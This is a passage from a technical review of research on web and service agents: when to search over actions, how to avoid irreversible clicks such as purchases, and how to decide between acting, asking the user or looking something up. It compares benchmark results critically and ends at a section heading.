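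| Tasks completed | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 61.2% | 0.0% |

As with the planning threshold, the main reported result is the best score. They don't mention using separate tasks to choose either threshold, which suggests that they tuned both on the test tasks.

Both models are also old, and the GPT-4-Turbo version dates from April 2024. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes for a search to correct, but it would also judge pages better, so it is hard to predict how much a current model would gain from this method.

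### CATTS: calling an arbiter only when the votes split

CATTS, Lee and colleagues' voting method, chooses an action without trying any out. If the votes at a step mostly agree, it carries out the most popular action. Otherwise, it calls an arbiter, a model that picks one of the candidate actions based on the instruction, the page and the earlier actions. In these experiments, the arbiter was the same model as the agent, gpt-oss-120b, with different instructions.

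The agent calls the arbiter when U > τ, where U is either the entropy of the votes or one minus their margin. If U is one minus the margin and τ is 0.5, a 4–1 vote has a margin of 0.6, so U is 0.4 and the agent follows the majority. A 3–2 vote has a margin of 0.2, so U is 0.8 and the agent calls the arbiter.

An arbiter that runs at every step sometimes overrules a majority that was right. In one task, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten sampled actions were to scroll down, which was correct because the category was further down the page. The arbiter picked "Pantry Staples" instead, and the run failed.

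Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in 495 runs with an arbiter at every step, counting how often the arbiter overruled a majority with a margin above 0.7.

| Strong majorities overruled in the run | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| One | 36.6% |
| Two or more | 29.6% |

The trend fits their explanation, but it doesn't prove that overruling caused the failures. Runs that go badly tend to have more steps, which give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority. A second comparison supports it more directly. Compared with agents that only voted, agents with an arbiter did 4.4 points worse on tasks where the votes mostly agreed and 4 to 6 points better on tasks with more disagreement.

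The table gives the main results, with five samples per step for every method except the first. The CATTS figures are for the version and threshold that worked best on each benchmark.

| Method | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
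| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

Lee and colleagues emphasize that CATTS completes more tasks than majority voting on WebArena-Lite while using fewer tokens. But voting is a poor baseline on Online-Mind2Web, where it did worse than a single sample and kept getting worse as they added samples, down to 15.1% with twenty.

Compared with taking one sample per step, CATTS raises success by 9.1 points on WebArena-Lite for about four times the tokens, and by 9.4 points on Online-Mind2Web for over five times the tokens. Each additional completed task takes roughly 3.4 million extra tokens on the first benchmark and 8 million on the second. Whether the gain justifies the extra tokens depends on the task and on the alternatives, such as using a stronger model with one sample.

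The gain is also probably a little smaller than the table shows, because the researchers chose the best threshold using the test tasks. With the margin version and five samples, a threshold of 0.5 gave 47.9%, but 0.4 gave 45.5% and 0.6 gave 44.2%, so the peak at 0.5 looks more like noise than a real optimum. Every threshold score corresponds to a whole number of the 165 tasks, which suggests single runs, whereas the voting results are averages of three. Across all the thresholds, CATTS averaged 45.6%, still 6.8 points above one sample.

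Lee and colleagues simulated a developer who chooses the threshold using a small set of tasks. With a tenth of the tasks, the chosen threshold scored about one point lower on average than the best threshold on WebArena-Lite, and between one and two points lower on Online-Mind2Web. The exact threshold therefore doesn't seem to matter much.

Results with other models vary. On WebArena-Lite with five samples, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed 42.2% of tasks by voting, 43.2% with an arbiter at every step, and 44.0% with CATTS. For Qwen3.5-122B, the figures were 34.5%, 35.8% and 40.6%. Qwen also completed 34.5% with one sample, so voting didn't improve its result. CATTS improved it by 6.1 points but used about five times as many tokens as a single sample.

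More elaborate deliberation worked about as well as a simple arbiter. A method in which the model repeatedly combines and revises its candidate actions, with up to 80 model calls per step, completed 43.6% of the WebArena-Lite tasks.

### Searching over plans instead of clicks

Most clicks on a page lead nowhere useful, so a tree of individual clicks contains many dead ends. *PLAN-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches over short subplans, such as "filter the results by price". A planning model proposes three subplans for the current page, and the search picks one using the standard selection formula. A second model, the operator, then turns it into clicks and typing.

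The reward for a subplan is the product of two scores. The first is 1 if the operator carried out the subplan and 0 if it didn't. The second estimates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to finishing the whole task. Suppose the agent filters a list of flights by price when the user only cares about the time. The first score is 1 but the second might be 0.2, so the reward is 0.2. If a filter doesn't take effect, the reward is 0, even if the subplan was a good idea.

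When a subplan fails, another model looks at what went wrong and rewrites the subplan, so that a good idea isn't rejected because of one bad click. The model proposes a different approach if the original was impossible, or keeps only the first manageable part if the subplan was reasonable but too long.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of tree on WebArena, using the same page format and the same set of actions.

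| Model | Monte Carlo search over actions | Monte Carlo search over subplans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 29.3% | 38.8% |

Searching over subplans also took 28% fewer actions in the browser. Some of the gain comes from the repairs and the two-part reward. In a separate test, success fell from 51.5% to 49.0% without repairs, and to 47.6% when the reward depended only on whether the operator had carried out the subplan. With that reward, the agent tended to keep completing subplans that brought it no closer to the goal.

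These comparisons are good evidence that subplans are easier to search than clicks, but support for the claim that PLAN-MCTS is the best agent on WebArena is much weaker. PLAN-MCTS completed 39.2% of tasks with GPT-4o, while AgentOccam is listed in the same table at 45.7% with GPT-4-Turbo and no tree search.

PLAN-MCTS doesn't measure how unsure the agent is before searching. An agent could perhaps follow its first subplan when samples agree and search only when they don't, but none of these experiments tested that.

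### Actions that search can't undo

Koh and colleagues' agent could go back to an earlier page because WebArena's sites are copies that researchers can reset, which they can't do with a real airline's site. If an agent presses "Confirm and pay" for the 11:15 flight to see the next page, it has bought the change and can't return to the same starting point to try the 14:30. WebUncertainty applies even its harshest penalty only after the agent has acted on the site.

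Koh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an online order, and say agents on real sites would have to exclude such actions from their search. Zhang and colleagues ran their search on live websites but describe no mechanism for irreversible actions. They recommend human oversight before anyone uses such agents for critical work.

WebOperator, Dihan and colleagues' agent, handles these actions within the search. It distinguishes between safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a menu, and destructive ones, which change data stored by the site or the browser. It works as follows:

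1. **Score before acting.** A model rates each candidate against a checklist of subgoals, without trying it.
2. **Flag risky actions.** Simple rules mark most button clicks, and presses of the Enter key, as possibly destructive. Buttons with labels such as "back" or "search" are exempt.
3. **Try safe actions first.** The agent generally postpones flagged actions until it has run out of safe ones to explore.
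4. **Check what happened.** After each action, the software looks at the requests the browser sent. A GET request normally just fetches data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change it.
5. **Start a new tree.** If the action changed stored data, the agent discards the old tree and continues from the current page, because the earlier pages may no longer be valid.

To go back to an earlier point, WebOperator opens a second browser tab, jumps to the nearest page with a stable address, and repeats the remaining steps there. At each step it compares the relevant part of the page with what it saw the first time. If they don't match, it closes the tab and abandons that branch, leaving the original tab unchanged.

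Dihan and colleagues added these parts one after another to an agent using GPT-4o, and tested each version on 155 WebArena tasks.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Several candidates per step, no tree search | 54.8% |
| With ordinary tree search | 51.6% |
| With destructive-action handling and direct jumps to earlier pages | 51.6% |
| With safe actions first | 58.7% |
| With backtracking in a second tab | 60.0% |

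The agent completed five fewer tasks with ordinary tree search. The largest gain came from changing the order in which the agent tried actions. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them, but they fit the WebUncertainty ablation, in which an agent with ordinary tree search also did worse than one without it.

WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks, well above the other tree-search agents that used GPT-4o. However, it could also look up examples from earlier runs on the same sites, so its search method isn't the only possible reason for the lead.

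The rules for spotting destructive actions are rough. Only about 37% of the actions they flagged changed stored data, so the agent postponed many harmless clicks. This makes the agent somewhat less efficient, but failing to flag a purchase would be much worse. The published rules treat every action as safe if the user isn't logged in, so an agent checking out as a guest could press "Place order" without a warning. They also treat links as safe, although some sites use links to confirm or cancel something. The browser-request check might detect an order, but only after it had gone through.

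Going back is also harder on a live site. If prices, advertisements or stock levels keep changing, the page in the second tab may never match the stored one. Dihan and colleagues say that on highly dynamic sites every attempt to go back might fail, so the agent would follow a single path, as it would without search.

An agent can avoid the risk of trying actions by having a model predict their results. *WebCoT* (2025) takes this approach from an earlier system, WebDreamer. GPT-4o describes and scores the pages that would probably follow each candidate action, and the agent carries out only the best action. This avoids unwanted purchases during the search, but the predictions take a lot of computation.

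The predictions are also limited to what the model can draw from its training and current input. A model can predict that "Confirm and pay" will charge the user's card, but it can't predict whether the 11:15 still has a seat. The agent has to check that on the airline's site, which it can do safely by opening the flight's details. It can also compare the fares for all three departures and back out of each one, but it still won't learn whether the user wanted to leave in the evening.

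## Finding out whether the user or the web has the missing information

An agent that knows it is missing information also has to work out whether to get it from the user or the web. It has to ask the user what they mean by "later", for example, but it should look up a ticket number that the airline has on file rather than make the user find it.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two mistakes with a customer who asks for a later flight. One agent correctly asks what "later" means, but then asks for a ticket number that it could have found with its own tools, and the task stalls. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights, but never asks what "later" means and books the wrong flight. The agent that succeeds asks what the customer prefers, then checks eligibility and availability in the airline's system.

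Today's leading models also ask poorly chosen questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on browser tasks for simulated users who put each request in their own words. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. An agent can also ask too early. For example, it might ask which year's figures the user wants before checking whether the site has figures for more than one year.

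### How PROUR splits the uncertainty

PROUR, the system that Li, Zhang and colleagues built, decides at each step whether to act, ask the user or look something up. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the conversation and writes one plausible reading of what the user wants. It does this five times, independently.
2. For each reading, it samples four possible next actions. Each consists of a tool and its settings, such as a flight search for a particular date.
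3. The software pools the valid actions and removes duplicates. The model then scores every action under every reading, using token probabilities, which gives one probability distribution per reading.
4. The software calculates how much the readings disagree and how much doubt remains within each one, and compares both numbers with thresholds.

This takes 30 model calls per decision: five for the readings, twenty for the actions and five for the scores.

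Let p₁ to p_K be the distributions under the K readings, p̄ their average, and H the entropy. Then:

- EU = (1/K) Σ H(p_k), the average doubt left within a reading.
- AU = H(p̄) − EU, the disagreement between readings.

AU and EU add up to the total entropy, H(p̄). They have the same names as ConActU's measures but different formulas. PROUR asks the user if AU is above 0.25. Otherwise, it looks something up if EU is above 0.20, and acts if neither is above its threshold.

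Here are three cases with two readings and two possible actions:

| Action probabilities under each reading | AU | EU | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.37 | 0.33 | Clarify |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.67 | Verify |
| (0.98, 0.02) and (0.98, 0.02) | 0 | 0.10 | Act |

The figures use natural logarithms, but base 2 would lead to the same decisions. In the flight example, the top row could be a choice between the 11:15 and the 19:05, where the right action depends on what the user meant. The middle row could be a choice between changing the ticket online and telling the user to phone, where the right action depends on the fare rules, whatever the user meant. In the bottom row, the agent is about to open the user's trip, which is right under either reading.

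In the top row, both numbers are over their thresholds, so the order of the checks matters. PROUR asks the user first because what it needs to look up may depend on the answer. If the user wants to fly tomorrow, checking for seats on tonight's flight wastes time.

A smaller model then writes the question, which goes to the user or, if it is about the world, to a verifier. The verifier is a model that can read the company's policy and use read-only tools. It must cite its evidence or reply that it doesn't have enough.

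The split only measures disagreement about the *next* action. If every interpretation of the request starts with listing the departures, AU is zero, so the agent lists them and doesn't ask the user anything until it has to pick a flight. This delay is mostly an advantage, since some questions turn out to be unnecessary.

A bigger weakness is that the split depends on the readings being specific. Suppose each reading only repeats that the user wants to leave later, and the model gives the 11:15 and the 19:05 equal probability under all of them. AU is then 0 and EU is 0.69, so PROUR tries to look up something that only the user knows. It can also miss a minority reading. If the model gives the 11:15 a probability of 0.9 under four readings and 0.1 under the fifth, AU is 0.248, just too low to trigger a question. And if all five readings interpret "later" as the next departure, PROUR detects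 no ambiguity.

### Why disagreement is "aleatoric" here

AU and EU stand for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the classical method uses these labels the other way round. It trains several models on the same data and gives them the same input. Disagreement between the models counts as epistemic uncertainty, because they would agree if they had all learned the truth. The average uncertainty within the individual models counts as aleatoric.

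PROUR follows *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), in which Hou, Liu and colleagues keep one model and vary its input. For the question "Who is the president of this country?", they add different clarifications, such as that the country is the US, and compare the answers. They call disagreement between the clarified versions aleatoric because no amount of training would tell the model which country the person meant. They treat the remaining uncertainty as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, assuming that ambiguity is the only aleatoric source, and acknowledge that this departs from the traditional definition.

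Once an agent can ask questions, the labels AU and EU depend partly on viewpoint. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the same doubt is irreducible when it arises but reducible if the agent asks. Li, Zhang and colleagues avoid the dispute by using AU and EU only as practical labels for where to look.

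### How often the user has the answer

To find out which source agents need more often, Li, Zhang and colleagues went through past retail and airline runs from tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They treated every reply or tool call as a decision. GPT-5.5 labeled whether each decision involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels by hand. This gave 19,022 events.

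| What the agent needed | Events | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To identify a customer, order or reservation | 6,438 | World |
| To look up the current state or other evidence | 3,880 | World |
| To check the details of a tool call | 2,356 | World |
| To learn the user's intent or preference | 2,075 | User |
| To check a calculation | 1,751 | World |
| To check that a plan was complete | 1,243 | World |
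| To look up something it asked the user for | 645 | World |
| To look up a rule or policy | 596 | World |
| To notice that part of the task was unfinished | 38 | World |

The world accounts for 89.1% of the events and the user for 10.9%. An agent that can only ask the user therefore lacks the right tool to resolve most of its uncertainties, at least in this kind of work.

The exact split is less certain because the largest category includes cases where the agent doesn't yet have the customer's user ID. With the ID, the agent can find a reservation by looking up the customer's profile, but the customer may have to supply the ID. Even if we assigned the whole category to the user, the world would still account for 55% of the events.

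Counting events also doesn't measure how much each one matters. To move a user to a "later" flight, an agent may need ten lookups and one answer from the user about what "later" means. It will still book the wrong flight if it doesn't get that answer.

### PROUR's results

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested PROUR on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the agent. They had used other retail tasks to set the thresholds and train the question-writing model. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

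| Method | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.40% | 28.9 |
| Ask-before-Plan, the best earlier method | 23.2% | 24.0% | 23.60% | 23.5 |
| Router that simply asks a model where to look | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.75% | 23.4 |
| PROUR, clarify only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.15% | 23.2 |
| PROUR, verify only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.85% | 30.7 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.17% | 21.3 |

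PROUR has the best average, but verification alone did slightly better on airline tasks and worse than the base agent on retail tasks. PROUR's lead over the clarify-only version is about three retail tasks and fewer than two airline tasks, so the evidence that both branches are needed is suggestive but not strong.

The entropy calculation explains only a small part of PROUR's 10.8-point improvement over the base agent. Replacing it with a simple prompt to choose between acting, clarifying and verifying reduced that gain by 2.4 points. The calculation was better than the prompt at matching labels on 240 airline decisions, with a macro-F1 of 74% against 54%. (F1 combines how many cases a method catches with how often it is right, and macro-F1 averages this over the three choices.) However, under the labelling rules, a missing order number or email address counted as a fact about the world,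 even when the agent had to ask the customer for it.

Good questions mattered more. With an untrained version of the same question-writing model, average success was only 22.51%. The training rewards a question by how much the answer raises the model's probability for the right target:

reward = log-probability of the target after the answer − log-probability before it

For questions to the user, the target is the user's true goal, and for lookups it is the next action in a reference solution. The log-probabilities are averaged per token, so the mean reward of about 0.7 by the end of training means that the answers roughly doubled the probability of a typical target token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training, wrote questions that worked about as well (28.80%).

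PROUR also helped stronger agents, raising the average success rate from 25.19% to 40.25% with Qwen3-32B and from 37.12% to 48.20% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On tau³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark that also covers telecom, the original small agent's success rate rose from 16.98% to 29.00%, compared with 27.23% for the best earlier method. All of these scores are far below the best recorded score on tau-bench, 88.2%, so it's unclear how much a leading model would gain from PROUR.

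A developer who changes the model that does the splitting should also set new thresholds. With GLM-4-32B in both roles, PROUR completed 33.26% of tasks using Qwen's thresholds and 37.00% using GLM's own thresholds of 0.20 and 0.08.

More checking stopped helping after a while. Li, Zhang and colleagues limited how many times PROUR could run its uncertainty check in each task:

| Maximum checks per task | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | No limit |
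|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 18.37% | 25.75% | 27.15% | 29.42% | 28.19% | 28.17% |
| Seconds per task | 515 | 481 | 538 | 559 | 669 | 697 |

The small drop after 16 could be chance, but the extra checks added time without improving results. Early checks seem most useful, since a limit of four worked better than checking at every fourth step throughout the task (23.00%).

These are service tasks in which the agent calls a company's functions instead of browsing, and the developer knows in advance which functions only read data. A web agent may have to open several pages to find the same fact, and often can't be sure that a button is safe to press. PROUR's rule could still apply to web agents, but nobody has shown that its thresholds or gains would carry over.

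### A cheaper way to detect an unclear request

Making thirty model calls per decision takes a lot of computation, and PROUR needs token probabilities that some providers don't reveal. Matsnev gets a rougher signal from a single call. Before choosing an action, the model rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 for fully specified to 1 for missing critical details. It rates its confidence in the action separately. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent asks the user.

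Matsnev tested this with five models on a simulated online shop and a text game about household chores, after removing details from half the tasks. In the game, the separate rating raised the F1 for asking on the right tasks by 73% compared with a single confidence score. But it isn't yet a reliable trigger for questions. An agent that asked on every task would have an F1 of 0.67, because it would catch every incomplete request and be right half the time. The new method averaged 0.68 in the game and 0.46 in the shop. Average task success across five benchmarks also fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, perhaps because the models used some of their reasoning for the ratings.

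### When the agent doesn't know who has the answer

Sometimes an agent can't tell in advance whether a fact is on record anywhere. If it searches and finds nothing, the user becomes a more likely source. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, express this as a formula. Let p be the initial probability that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

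q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

Suppose the probability p that the records contain the fact is 0.6, and the probability α that a search finds it if it is there is 0.5. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance is 21%, and after two it is 14%. By then, the probability that the records contain the fact has fallen from 60% to 27%. The agent should account for these failures when deciding whether to search again, though the decision also depends on the time and effort that searching and asking take. The developer would have to estimate p and α from past tasks.

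Web-search agents often keep searching when they should ask. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, wrote 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, and made some steps ambiguous, so that several people, products or versions fitted the description. The agents could search, ask a simulated user, or answer. At ambiguous steps, nine models had these average success rates:

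| What the agent did | Success at the step |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched heavily, then guessed | 51.9% |

The first figure is high partly because the simulated user had a clue that settled each ambiguity. Agents also search more at hard steps, which may be why heavy searching did worse than quick guessing. Still, the result fits the formula, because another search can turn up more candidates but can't show which one the user had in mind. The agents noticed a factual error in the question, which conflicts with what they find online, more easily than a description that fits several things equally well.

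The missing information may also be in the user's own history. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Past reservations show which restaurant it is, but the agent has to ask about the time and the number of people. On 130 phone tasks of this kind, Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It asked about just 44.2% of the details that only the user knew, and roughly a third of its requests for information were unnecessary.

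### Gathering evidence before making a plan

PROUR looks for information when it is unsure of the next action. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) introduces InfoSeeker, which looks for information before it plans. The model first takes actions solely to learn how the environment works, then summarises what it found and writes a plan for the task. If the plan fails, it investigates again before writing another.

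This helps most when the agent's assumptions are wrong. In one test, a simulated robot arm always missed its commanded position by the same amount. InfoSeeker made a few trial moves, worked out the error and corrected for it. With Gemini Flash 2.0, it succeeded in 80% of these tasks, compared with 6% for the best earlier method. The paper's headline gain of 74 points comes from this result. With GPT-4o, the figures were only 22% and 12%.

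In a separate block-stacking test where the agent couldn't see what it was already holding, adding the investigation step to an ordinary planner raised its success rate from 42% to 82%. InfoSeeker's most common failure was drawing the wrong conclusion from what it had found.

The evidence for web tasks is much weaker. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents gather information and propose a trip, InfoSeeker passed 6.11% of the tasks and the best earlier method passed 5.56%. These scores are consistent with 11 and 10 successes out of 180. However, InfoSeeker detected that "Washington" could mean the state or the capital, which the other methods missed.

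Fang and Ke tell the model to reset the environment after each test. An airline's customer can't do that, so a web agent would have to limit its investigation to reading. Before planning the flight change, for example, it could read the fare rules and the list of departures, then ask the user which of the available flights counts as "later".

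## Working out whether a question is worth asking

Even when only the user has the missing information, getting it may not be worth the interruption. If an agent is 95% sure the user wants the 14:30 flight, whether it should ask depends on how bad it would be to book the wrong flight and how much the user minds being asked.

### Asking whenever confidence is low

The simplest rule is a fixed confidence threshold, which ignores both considerations. The phone agent in *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide when to ask for help.

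The researchers started with OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, and ran it on real phones while GPT-4o supervised. GPT-4o scored each proposed action from 1 to 5. If the action scored 5, the phone carried it out; otherwise, it carried out GPT-4o's own choice. The researchers cleaned up these records and used them to train the small model to output a score with every action. When the trained model gives an action a score below the threshold, a person supplies the right action.

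On the researchers' own test of difficult phone tasks, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed 14.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new data raised this to 55.9%, and OS-Kairos reached 88.2%. But OS-Kairos had help at its doubtful steps and the other two worked alone, so some of its lead comes from the helper. In a live test with 50 instructions, OS-Kairos completed 32% of the tasks when GPT-4o answered its requests and 70% when a person did.

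More than 70% of the agent's requests came at steps where it needed help. Raising the threshold improved success because a person then did more of the work. But the scoring did not penalize requests, so developers can't use these results to decide where to set the threshold.

### Learning which situations call for a question

A low score also doesn't tell the person what the problem is. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to OS-Kairos in *VeriOS*, and add that the person has to take over the screen to help. Their agent learns to sort each screen into one of five types: normal, abnormal (such as a lost connection), sensitive (such as a button that shares the user's location), missing information, and several possible choices. It acts on normal screens, but on any other type it asks a specific question, reads the answer and then acts. It can't ask twice at the same step.

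The researchers collected 622 screenshots from phones, computers, tablets and websites, about 60% of them from the four troublesome types. They split each training example in two, using one half to train the model to recognise the situation and write the question, and the other to train it to choose an action once it had the answer. The table gives the share of correct actions for one model before and after all the training.

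| Situation | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | VeriOS version |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible choices | 9.5% | 47.6% |
| Missing information | 14.3% | 73.2% |
| Abnormal screen | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 77.8% | 94.1% |
| Normal screen | 61.0% | 70.1% |
| All screens | 45.5% | 73.8% |

The untrained model apparently had to act without an answer, so the answers themselves must explain part of the gain. The second row is also weak evidence, because the published percentages fit a test set with only 14 screenshots of that type. Recognising the type of situation remained difficult. A smaller VeriOS model named the right type for only 80.2% of screens, though untrained models managed just 47% to 61%.

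VeriOS partly accounts for stakes by always asking the user a question when a screen is sensitive, but it does so even when the user has already made their wishes clear. A confidence threshold ignores stakes, because it requires the same confidence for choosing a filter as for making a payment.

### The value of an answer

Decision theory combines confidence and stakes by valuing an answer according to how much it improves the decision. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) the worth of action a to a user who wants θ. The calculation then has four steps:

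1. Find the value of the best action available now: V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).
2. For each possible answer y to a question, work out the new beliefs b_y and the value of the best action under them, V(b_y).
3. Average those values over the answers, weighting each by its probability: Σ p(y) V(b_y).
4. Subtract the value now and the cost of asking, c. Ask if the result is above zero.

In one formula, the agent asks when

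Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c > 0.

Under this rule, an answer has no value if it wouldn't change the agent's action, however much it reveals about the user. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help the agent choose between them, but asking when the user has to arrive might.

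Methods based on entropy can overlook how serious a mistake would be. *CLAIM* (2026) chooses questions only by how much they reduce the entropy of the possible answers to the user's request, which measures how far they narrow those answers down. PROUR's entropy thresholds also stay the same however serious a mistake would be.

Suppose an agent is about to buy something. The right product is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one is worth −L. The agent's current choice is right with probability p. Asking the user a question reduces the value to the user by c and always settles which product is right.

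- Buying now is worth p − (1 − p)L on average.
- Asking first is worth 1 − c.

Asking is better when 1 − c > p − (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c/(1 + L).

Suppose an agent is 90% sure it has the right item, a correct purchase is worth 1, and asking first lowers that value by 0.2. If a wrong purchase loses nothing (L = 0), buying now is worth 0.9 and asking is worth 0.8, so the agent should buy. The confidence it needs to buy without asking is 0.80. If a wrong purchase loses 4 (L = 4), buying now is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and asking is still worth 0.8, so the agent should ask. The confidence it needs has risen to 0.96.

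### How stakes and reversibility move the threshold

The table gives the confidence below which the agent should ask, for different losses and question costs.

| Loss from a wrong purchase (L) | Question costs 0.05 | Question costs 0.2 | Question costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 90% | 75% |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 19 | 99.75% | 99% | 97.5% |

No single column or row would suit all of a web agent's decisions, which is the main problem with a fixed threshold.

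The quantity 1 + L is the difference in value between a right and a wrong choice, so the rule also works with amounts of money. Suppose the wrong flight would cost the user a second €60 change fee, and the user would pay €1 to avoid a question. The agent should ask if it is less than 98.3% sure (1 − 1/60). If the mistake would only be a wrong filter, which takes ten cents' worth of the user's time to remove, the agent should never ask, because even a certain mistake would cost less than the question.

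Reversibility reduces this gap only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a shop allows free cancellation for an hour and the user doesn't look at the order until the evening, the agent should treat the purchase as irreversible.

An answer doesn't always remove the agent's uncertainty. If it would raise the agent's probability of being right from p to p′, the agent should ask when (p′ − p)(1 + L) > c. With L = 4 and a penalty for asking of c = 0.2, a question that raises the probability from 90% to 95% is worth 0.25, just enough to justify asking. A question that raises it only to 93% is worth 0.15, so the agent shouldn't ask.

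### Letting a language model do the estimating

The formula needs probabilities that a web agent doesn't have. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get them by prompting a language model, with no training. The agent works as follows:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes/no or multiple choice.
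3. For each question, it predicts how a user would answer under each possibility. Together with the probabilities from the first step, this gives the chance of each answer.
4. The model imagines receiving each answer and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The software calculates the value of each question, subtracts the cost, and asks the best one if the result is positive. Otherwise the agent acts.

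Dong and colleagues tested this on four tasks. In the first, the agent had to guess one of 100 animals by asking yes/no questions, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 medical conditions, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the third, it saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to predict their next choice from three options. The fourth was an ambiguous version of WebShop, the simulated online shop. The researchers removed details from the shopping requests, turning "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" into something like "buy a t-shirt". GPT-4o then scored the purchase from 0 to 1 against the product the user had wanted.

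The comparison methods asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, let the model decide, or asked until the model's confidence reached a threshold. The table compares the value-of-information agent ("VoI") with the best of these in each case. Scores are reported after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. The animal and medical scores are combined. The published figures match the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, where the maximum total is 20.

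| Task | Cost per question | GPT-4.1: VoI | GPT-4.1: best other | Gemini 2.5 Flash: VoI | Gemini 2.5 Flash: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 7.38 | 5.96 |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Ambiguous WebShop | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
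| Ambiguous WebShop | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The best other method changes from row to row, and a developer would have to find it by trial and error, so it is useful that the calculation comes close to it every time without tuning. But on WebShop, the task most like web browsing, the calculation only tied when the penalty for asking was low and did slightly worse when the penalty was higher.

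Dong and colleagues emphasize that the calculation scored 14.14 with GPT-4.1, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. However, the best alternative was an agent that asked up to 20 questions every time, which scored slightly higher than the calculation, at 14.40.

The largest gain they claim, 1.36 points, comes from a separate test of Gemini on the animal and medical tasks at five question costs:

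| Cost per question | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoI | 8.64 | 7.72 | 5.01 | 1.38 | −0.96 |
| Best other method | 8.30 | 6.88 | 3.65 | 2.28 | 0 |

The abstract describes the 1.36 lead, measured at a cost of 0.05, as a gain in "high-cost settings". But at the two highest costs, the calculation lost by 0.90 and 0.96. At a cost of 0.20, an agent that never asked anything would have done better. The two tables are also inconsistent, since the lead at a cost of 0.05 is only 0.26 in the first.

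According to the paper, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions overall. The published tables don't identify those 20 conditions, and they show the method behind in five. Three of those shortfalls are small enough that the researchers may have counted them as matches. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the calculation usually does about as well as a tuned rule, and sometimes better.

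In one pair of games, the VoI agent asked more questions than the threshold agent when the stakes were high and fewer when they were low, as intended. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both games. In the diagnosis game, the threshold agent, which had a 90% confidence threshold, stopped after nine questions and wrongly chose irritable bowel syndrome. The VoI agent asked four more and correctly chose constipation. In the animal game, the VoI agent stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and guessed correctly, while the threshold agent continued to question 17. This pair isn't typical of GPT-4.1, whose VoI agent asked more questions on average than the threshold agent in both kinds of game.

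### When the user can correct the agent

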